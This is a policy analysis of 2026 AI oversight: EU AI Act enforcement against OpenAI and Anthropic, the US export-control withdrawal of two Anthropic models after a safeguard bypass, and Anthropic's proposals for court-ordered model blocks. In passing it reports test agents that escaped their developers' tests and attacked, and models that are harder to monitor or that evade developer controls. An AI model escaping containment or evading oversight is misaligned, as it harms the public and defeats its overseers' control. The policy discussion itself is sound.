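Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's questions included how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

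In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 6 December, more than four months after the powers took effect, the Commission had not announced any fines or model restrictions under these rules.

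In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society organizations called for the Commission to use its full range of powers, up to removing models from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They also criticized the EU for relying on developers' own statements about matters such as computing power and test results, and asked for more capacity to check them.

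### Whether the Act covers escaped test agents

A case against OpenAI or Anthropic might fail because the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The attacks happened during tests, so some lawyers think they fall outside the Act, according to Constantin. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

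The Commission has a stronger argument if a company had already released the model involved, or an earlier version of it, because the duty to manage systemic risk would then apply. For a model that nobody outside the company had used, the exemption is harder to avoid. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to reach Hugging Face.

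If the companies' reading is right, the Commission could withdraw a model after release but might have no power over the tests that caused the worst known incidents of 2026. It would also struggle to evaluate a dangerous model that its developer kept for internal use. The companies must still answer requests about their released models, and the Commission can fine them for misleading answers.

### Older models and the 2026 amendments

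Developers have extra time, until 2 August 2027, to bring models they put on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act's requirements, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The Commission generally treats a developer's further training of its own model as part of the same model, so a developer that updates an older model instead of replacing it might claim the later date even if the model has become much more capable since 2025.

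The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. It did not give frontier developers more time. The Commission's text of 27 July marks what the Omnibus added or changed, and Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 have no marks.

### A small office with broad powers

The AI Office has few people for this work. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. The Next Web reported in July that the unit responsible for the new powers had 36 people. That is about one person for each of the more than 30 companies it has to question, without counting the time needed to test models or defend decisions in court. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the EU was expanding the office.

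The office can call on the Scientific Panel, which held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents and the difficulty of monitoring new models. The office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise on testing. Companies and individuals can report suspected violations through a complaint tool. Employees can use a separate whistleblower channel, which may be the office's best source of information about internal use.

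Officials are still working out how outside evaluators should operate inside a developer. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which independent experts get employee-like access to a company's models, staff and records over a long period. Questions for discussion include who is qualified to be an embedded evaluator, how long evaluators should stay, and when a developer may redact their findings.

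## The US order that withdrew two Anthropic models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. Unlike the European Commission, the government had no law for withdrawing AI models. It instead used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. Both models were back online on 1 July.

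### A voluntary review that ruled out licensing

President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary 30-day review of unreleased models. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones counted as "covered frontier models".

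Trump's order also states that nothing in its section on reviews authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Just Security, a legal journal, noted that he could not lawfully have required either without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. But the disclaimer applies only to that section and did not limit officials' existing powers under other laws, including export control.

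### Three days on the market

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable to the general public with added classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block hacking requests. It gave Mythos to a small group of partners that defend computer systems. CEPA, a Washington think tank, writes that the US and UK governments both reviewed Fable before its release.

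Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the US government learned of their report. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to have a license to give any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, and the law firm HSF Kramer writes that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled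 both models for everyone.

Two weeks of negotiation followed. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organizations use Mythos again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as writing, without giving details, that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for both models. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

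According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company in the meantime trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, computing power for government tests, and prompt warnings about serious weaknesses. The government therefore got much more than a fix for the flaw it had complained about. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

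### How export law could reach a chatbot

American companies need a license to export certain items that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs this licensing system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Exports can include disclosures within the United States, so a company that shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California has made a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country.

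BIS can also notify a company privately, through an "is informed" letter, that it needs a license for certain transactions. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new regulation. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

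The order is lawful only if export law controls AI models. The law covers goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use some other controlled item. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick never identified that other item. Rozenshtein considers a model's weights the clearest fit, but Anthropic's customers never receive them. A control on weights alone would mainly have affected the company's foreign staff, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Rozenshtein also suggests that a model's answers could count as technology if they contain information needed for a cyberattack. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves, not particular answers.

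Using a model over the internet also has to count as an export. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that members thought the existing law did not cover it.

The government's best reply is based on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If a Chinese company can copy much of Fable's ability by collecting enough answers, giving it access to Fable is close to transferring technology. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

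The order's scope is just as hard to defend. The provision on military intelligence covers a defined set of countries, but Lutnick restricted access for Canadians and Germans as well as Russians. Rozenshtein thought the legal theory was plausible on its face, while the Harvard Law Review called it novel and uncertain. A court might have upheld a control on the weights, but the ban on ordinary foreign customers had much weaker legal support.

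### What officials knew and how Anthropic could object

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood the technique to consist of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Sacks, by contrast, described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

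When Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models, many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable did little to stop attackers, who could have used another model. Officials could still have feared that someone would extend the technique to the rarer hacking abilities that Fable shares with Mythos. Anthropic found no sign of this, but it had an interest in finding none, and the government published no tests of its own.

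Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House hearing in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, did such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency order to withdraw the model.

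Anthropic had few ways to object. It could apply for a license, ask BIS to reconsider, or sue. But the 2018 act exempts most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. To win in court, Anthropic would have had to show that Lutnick exceeded his legal powers or violated the Constitution, not just that he misjudged the danger.

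One customer, the legal software company Legion LegalTech, which has staff in Canada, sued in a federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled, The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued that the order exceeded the export statutes and took away its contractual right to use Fable, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before a judge had ruled on whether the order was lawful.

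On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick 12 questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence Commerce had, whether other models had the same abilities, who would decide when to restore access, and whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act sets for emerging technologies. Kessler said at the hearing that no review by other agencies was necessary, because letters like Commerce's do not go through the same process as license applications. That does not fully answer the question about emerging technologies, which have a separate procedure.

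### What the withdrawal cost

Anthropic's accounts of the episode include no figure for lost sales. If a model earned its developer $200 million a month after costs, nearly 19 days offline would cost about $125 million, or 125 times the maximum penalty for a violation of California's SB 53. The actual loss may have been smaller because customers could switch to Anthropic's older models.

Some of the burden on customers was administrative. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every internal tool that sent requests to the two models and to check which foreign employees could use them. Legion described its harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential". That is surprising because Fable had been on sale for only three days, although the complaint calls it integral to Legion's platform.

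The order also took Mythos away from the people using it to protect computer systems. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and called the government's response an "own goal" for national defense. After the models returned, the new classifier made Fable less useful by blocking more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The classifier protects against a technique that Anthropic considers minor.

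### A request that OpenAI could hardly refuse

On 26 June, the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

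This 12-day delay involved no order, so OpenAI had nothing to appeal. But refusing was still risky, given the recent order against Anthropic. For example, if a block would cost a developer $125 million and a limited launch would cost $40 million, the developer can expect to save money by agreeing to the limited launch when the chance that refusal would lead to a block is above 32%. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not use the voluntary process.

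However, using the voluntary process does not protect a developer from a withdrawal order. Anthropic had let the government test Fable before release and still had to withdraw it. A developer might reasonably conclude that good relations with officials matter more than test results.

### Speed, secrecy and retaliation

Supporters of the order can point out that Fable was already available to hundreds of millions of people. If the bypass had been as serious as Sacks believed, attackers could have used it while officials drafted a regulation or prepared a lawsuit. Secrecy also has a purpose, because publishing the details might have taught others the technique before Anthropic blocked it. Sacks called the order a last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Kessler rejected calls for more rulemaking, saying he did not think more regulation "equates to more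 national security".

These arguments justify a fast order and some secrecy about the technique, but they don't explain why Lutnick could not state what standard Anthropic had failed to meet. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) complained that developers could not know the rule in advance and that the public learned of the order from Anthropic. He also argued that the government should treat like cases alike, so if Fable's hacking abilities justified a ban, officials should have sent letters to other developers too.

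The unequal treatment led some critics to suspect retaliation. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that it had been right to expel the company. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had already joined the Cato Institute and others in backing Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon in its *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). In an EFF article, *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026) called the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best".

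There is also evidence against that suspicion. The complaint came from Amazon, which loses money when Anthropic does. Commerce lifted the order within three weeks, and officials asked OpenAI to limit its next model as well. Hegseth's remark shows that one senior official was pleased, but it doesn't show that Lutnick acted for the same reason. But when an order is secret and gives no reasons, the question is almost impossible to settle, even if the government acted in good faith.

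The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the order, the OpenAI request and the voluntary review together amount to licensing. It imagines a White House that secretly gives the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and secretly refuses it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the example shows how much discretion officials gain when they help choose a model's first users.

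### Whether blocking a model is censorship

Some lawyers object on free speech grounds that withdrawing a language model prevents an enormous amount of writing. This would make such an order a prior restraint, which is a government order that forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. US courts presume prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed publication would damage national security.

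The closest precedent involves export controls. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed a license to publish encryption software online. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, so it does not bind other judges. The government relaxed its rules before the full court decided.

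The government could reply that Bernstein wanted to publish code that other mathematicians would read, whereas nobody reads a model's weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech at all. The government's reply works better for weights than for the text a model produces, which people read and use in their own writing.

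Another reply is that Lutnick was concerned with hacking, not with opinions. Courts are more lenient toward rules that restrict speech only as a side effect, but those rules still can't restrict much more speech than necessary. Blocking all of Fable also stopped people from using it for essays and medical research. An order to block only hacking requests would have been easier to defend. The government could answer that users still had every other Claude model, so they lost little ability to express themselves.

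Officials could also point out that foreigners abroad generally have no free-speech rights under the First Amendment. But the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, who do have those rights, and Americans have a right to receive information from others. The order did not formally apply to American users, but they lost access because Anthropic could not separate them from other users in 90 minutes, a result officials could have foreseen.

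National security is the government's strongest argument, but the government usually has to support it with evidence. For the June 2026 order, Lutnick did not have to persuade a judge. In 1979, by contrast, the government had to go to court and submit sworn statements about the danger before a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine from publishing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb.

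The free speech case is therefore stronger against the procedure used in June than against blocking models in general. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court allowed licensing only if the censor decided quickly, went to court promptly and carried the burden of proof. A blocking law could include the same protections, and Vagle recommends that any licensing of weights include First Amendment safeguards, whether or not weights are speech. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser whom thezvi quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, wants critics to sue over the June order on free speech grounds. He expects that AI regulation could survive such lawsuits if it focused on the companies that build frontier models instead of the models themselves.

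Open-weight models may be harder to restrict, because releasing one looks more like publishing a document than selling a service. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models.

### The secret framework and the White House Accord

The White House did not publish the voluntary review framework that it says it finalized on 1 August. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal offices on 1 September to make them disclose the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority behind it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether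 it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could obstruct testing by Britain's AI Security Institute or the EU's AI Office. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release details.

Officials have a good reason to keep test questions from developers, which EU rules also allow, but no good reason to hide deadlines, the procedure for objecting, or the names of the people who decide.

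On 29 September, companies made formal but voluntary commitments by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what to measure companies against.

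A company that misses these deadlines breaks no law, though it may worry that Commerce will send another letter. The auditors could give officials better evidence for restricting a model by providing an independent review of its safeguards, so that officials need not rely on one company's report about another's product.

### What a written power would change

Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023 also relied on a law not written for frontier AI. The table compares the block with the June order.

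| | ChatGPT in Italy | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Data protection | Export control |
| Reasons | Published in the order | None in the letter |
| Terms for return | Seven public conditions, set after 12 days | Private negotiation |
| Court review | Appeal within 60 days | Limited to legal powers and constitutional claims |
| Time offline | About four weeks | Nearly 19 days |

The American block ended sooner than the Italian one despite its lack of procedure, but other developers learned much less from it. A company could read the Italian order and change its own privacy policy, but nobody outside the government knows how serious a bypass has to be before Commerce withdraws a model. Anthropic argues that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, and that a rule treating one as grounds for withdrawal would essentially halt all new releases.

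A law could set a clearer test. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for scoring such bypasses. It measures how much a technique adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if weaker models can do the same things. Developers would benefit from a lenient scale, so a regulator would need to set the score that triggers a block.

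Many critics of the June order want the government to have this kind of blocking power. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the decision. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, published a proposal for an agency, created by statute, to review AI security. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* is partly sympathetic to Commerce, because the department may have no option except private, one-off orders until the government accepts broader safety rules.

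A written power also has weaknesses. Legislators cannot foresee every danger, and a developer's lawyers will look for harms that the definitions leave out. An emergency clause can cover some of these, but the vaguer it is, the more it resembles the power Lutnick used. A new law would also leave export controls in place, so an official who could not meet the new law's standard of evidence could send another letter under them instead, unless Congress made the new power exclusive, as some bills would.

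## Anthropic's proposal for court-ordered blocks and revenue-scaled penalties

In June 2026, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. That same month, Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework proposed a blocking power written for AI, along with penalties that would grow with a developer's revenue (Anthropic, 2026). The framework is addressed mainly to the US federal government. Over the next six months, the company also circulated a draft bill, wrote to California's governor and published a new outline by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The versions differ on how much danger justifies a block and on who decides.

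### What the June framework would allow

The framework applies to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold as the EU's, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Company B, the smaller of the two hypothetical developers, could be covered because of its spending, although SB 53's penalties don't apply to it.

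Covered developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly engage an independent evaluator to review it in public. A government agency could act if it found any of these violations:

- The developer did not complete and publish a required report or evaluation.
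- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator found that its models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards.

The agency could then seek a fine, or stop the developer from deploying further covered models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could restrict models already in use. A developer that refused to give an evaluator access could lose the right to release its next model, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. That risk is a much stronger incentive to comply than SB 53's $1 million penalty for a missing report.

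Anthropic lists several safeguards against abuse of this power and lets legislators choose among them. The agency might have to sue for each remedy instead of imposing it itself, with temporary measures or a faster trial available when a catastrophe is imminent. It could act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of a model's risk. It would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could challenge its decisions in an expedited court case.

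The ban on independent risk judgments would make the agency depend on evaluators. If a government laboratory found that a model could help design a pathogen, and the developer's evaluator had missed it, the agency could not act on that finding. It would have to argue that the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time, which may not be true. The ban would matter less if a government agency took over the evaluator's job, which Anthropic considers ideal.

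In his June essay, Amodei wrote that governments should block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards. Unlike the aircraft rules he takes as a template, the framework does not require a developer to wait for an evaluator before releasing a model. If the evaluator reviews only the six-monthly risk reports, a developer could release a model in February and get the first outside review in August. If the model were open-weight, people would have had copies for months by then.

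### A penalty with no percentage

Under the framework, penalties for skipping evaluations, failing to publish a safety framework or failing to report incidents should "scale with global annual revenue" and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic gives no rate. At 0.13% of revenue, about the rate the European Commission has charged under the Digital Markets Act, Company A, the larger hypothetical developer, would pay $65 million. At 10%, it would pay $5 billion. Both penalties scale with revenue, but only the larger exceeds the $4 billion needed to deter an early release.

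Legislators would also have to decide whether the percentage is a ceiling or a fixed rate, whether a parent company's revenue counts, and how steeply penalties rise with each violation. Rising penalties do little to deter a developer that needs to break the rules only once, for example by publishing a dangerous model's weights.

The framework also uses spending to decide which companies it covers, but not to set their penalties. A laboratory that spends $3 billion a year on research and earns $50 million would have to follow the rules, yet a penalty of 10% of its revenue would cost it only $5 million. A minimum sum, like the one in the EU AI Act, would reduce this problem.

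Anthropic's proposal is also unclear about whether revenue would determine the fine for the most serious offence, deploying an inadequately safeguarded model. The framework ties penalties to revenue when a developer skips tests or paperwork, but lists fines for such deployments separately, without mentioning revenue. The summary published with Amodei's essay, however, links revenue-based penalties to the power to block dangerous deployments. A legislature that followed the framework's wording could fine a developer a share of its revenue for a missing report but a fixed sum for a dangerous release.

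### The narrower bill of October

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. A company spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). However, the bill's power to block releases was much narrower than the framework's.

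The government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. These thresholds match California law and resemble those in the FRONTIER Act. But the June framework, like SB 53, refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk, and "imminent" is harder to prove. A missing or badly conducted evaluation would no longer be grounds for a block.

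The Commerce Department would have to take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, as TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) explains. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) adds that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. In June, Anthropic had called for published standards and suggested exploring licenses.

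The draft seems to have dropped the revenue-scaled penalties. TechSpot's account of it mentions no fines, and neither does Hashim's comparison with the FRONTIER Act. The draft may still include fines of some kind, because otherwise a developer could skip its evaluations without penalty. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft did not include everything the company would like to see in law.

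### How the draft would handle a dangerous model

Suppose Company A sells access to a new model, and the evaluator it hired finds that the model can guide an amateur through making a deadly pathogen. The evaluator must tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment. If it finds the danger in the first week of an eight-week review, it could wait seven weeks before the 72 hours begin.

Company A may pay the evaluator as long as the fee does not depend on the result. That rule prevents a bonus for a favorable report, but Company A still chooses which evaluator to hire next year. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Hashim, expects auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price.

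The evaluator must also decide whether the risk is imminent. The model can already help make a pathogen, but the evaluator knows of nobody who is trying to make one. Commerce could argue that any customer might start today. Company A would answer that the work takes months and that the criminal may not exist. The test in US workplace safety law is more practical. It covers dangers that could kill or seriously injure someone before ordinary enforcement can remove them.

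An imminence test works even worse for dangers that grow with each new model. In September, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Commerce could call that danger foreseeable, but it would struggle to call it imminent until little time was left to prevent it.

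If Commerce sues, it must make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's. This reverses the June framework, under which the evaluator's finding was enough and the agency's own view did not count. Commerce's staff would need to repeat the tests or find other evidence, and they may have no access to the company. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that an evaluator chosen by the developer is probably the government's only way to see what happens inside the company.

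The judge would then decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would probably weigh that harm anyway, since Commerce has to prove the danger to win. But Company A could put a figure on its lost sales, while Commerce could offer only an uncertain estimate of a disaster. The reported wording specifies how bad the harm must be but not how likely, so if Commerce proved a 1% chance of an epidemic, the judge would have little guidance on whether that justified a block.

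Customers could keep using the model throughout. Cimino says Anthropic wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replies that a judge in a workplace case can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. He wants the same for AI, so that the model is taken offline before the case is argued.

Requiring three decisions prevents many mistaken blocks, but it also lets more dangerous models through. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, a government that blocked every model the evaluator flagged would stop nine dangerous ones and about 50 safe ones. If Commerce and the judge must also approve each block, and each independently decides correctly 80% of the time, the government would block about six dangerous models and two safe ones.

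The extra steps therefore prevent about 48 safe models from being blocked and let about three additional dangerous ones through. If each mistaken block costs $1 billion, the extra steps are worthwhile only if a dangerous model does less than about $15 billion of harm on average. In practice, Commerce and the judge would look at much of the same evidence and would tend to make the same mistakes, so the extra steps would spare fewer safe models and let fewer additional dangerous ones through.

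### Closing the other routes to a block

The draft would bar any other federal department or agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. It would also override state frontier AI laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concludes that the draft would probably make a court-ordered block harder to obtain than it is under existing law.

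After its experience in June, Anthropic had reason to want a single, predictable procedure. The Institute for Law & AI has also argued that legislators should act as soon as possible to fix a serious problem: improvised government action under laws not designed for frontier AI, with no due process for the company. But Cimino says the draft would not replace export controls. If he is right, the draft would take powers from states and other agencies but leave Commerce with the export-control power it used against Anthropic in June.

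Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to rewrite the provisions on state law, which it admitted were "not precise enough". Cimino wanted to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate developers' ability to shut models down. He did not list state power to block a model.

Yet Anthropic had asked California to create such a power the day before the draft became public. Governor Newsom had set up a working group in September to suggest stronger AI safety laws, and the company replied in a letter dated 15 October. Stanciuc (2026) describes the plan in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*. Evaluators would report dangers to the state's attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophic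 harm. The order could cover the model's release, internal use or further development. Anthropic may have seen state blocks as a fallback in case Congress did nothing, but its own federal draft would have abolished them.

The letter has a better plan for paying evaluators than the draft does. Developers would contribute to a state-run fund instead of paying their auditors directly. Anthropic agreed that developers should be able to shut down their models quickly, but thought a law covering only shutdowns could create a false sense of security. It also suggested narrower measures, such as turning off a single AI agent or cutting off one customer.

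### Blocks on training

In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would go further than any earlier version. The government could block internal training as well as releases, after testing by agencies or outside organizations they license. Companies would have to assess risks each time they began training a frontier model or deployed one internally.

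| | Framework, June | Draft bill, October | Letter to Newsom, October | Essay, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block | An agency, perhaps only through a court | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | A court, at the attorney general's request | The government, through an administrative process |
| Danger required | Significant risk of catastrophic harm, or a failed evaluation duty | Foreseeable, imminent risk above the thresholds | Near-term risk of catastrophic harm | Unacceptable risk to the public |
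| What a block can cover | New deployments and, in extreme cases, existing ones | Release or use | Release, internal use and further work | Release, internal use and training |
| State safety laws | Congress may override them only with an equally strong law | Mostly overridden | Strengthened | Free to go further in most areas |

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei's condition that blocks need a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary, secret decisions. That phrase could describe an agency order that a developer challenges afterwards, or a procedure that ends in court. The choice determines whether a dangerous model stays in use during the legal dispute. "Unacceptable risk" is also much vaguer than the draft's thresholds. It would let officials act earlier but also give them more of the discretion that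 Anthropic complained about in June.

Amodei's position on state law changed too. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes him as saying a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". Stanton's account of Amodei's five principles does not include fines.

The essay also calls for a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successors. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A court case that kept a model offline for six weeks would therefore set the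 developer back even if it won.

### A company that drafts its own rules

When Amodei published his June essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. In September, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had led critics to accuse it of regulatory capture, which means bending rules to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The June framework is evidence against this, because it exempts companies that earn less than $500 million from AI and spend less than $1 billion on research. Any company large enough to be covered could easily afford an evaluation. A limit on the speed of progress is more open to suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and a rule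 that slows every developer equally would tend to preserve its lead.

Critics of the October draft accuse Anthropic of nearly the opposite, writing weak rules to protect itself. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, warns that regulated companies tend to propose standards they can meet, though he gives Anthropic some credit for proposing a test that a court can enforce. Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company targeted by a capricious government. This reading explains the demanding court procedure, but not why the draft would let evaluators certify themselves.

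Amodei replies that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, since a single careless developer could endanger the public. This is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't answer the objection to Anthropic drafting them. Legislators can write the definitions, set the burden of proof and make the rules on evaluators themselves, while still using a company's technical knowledge.

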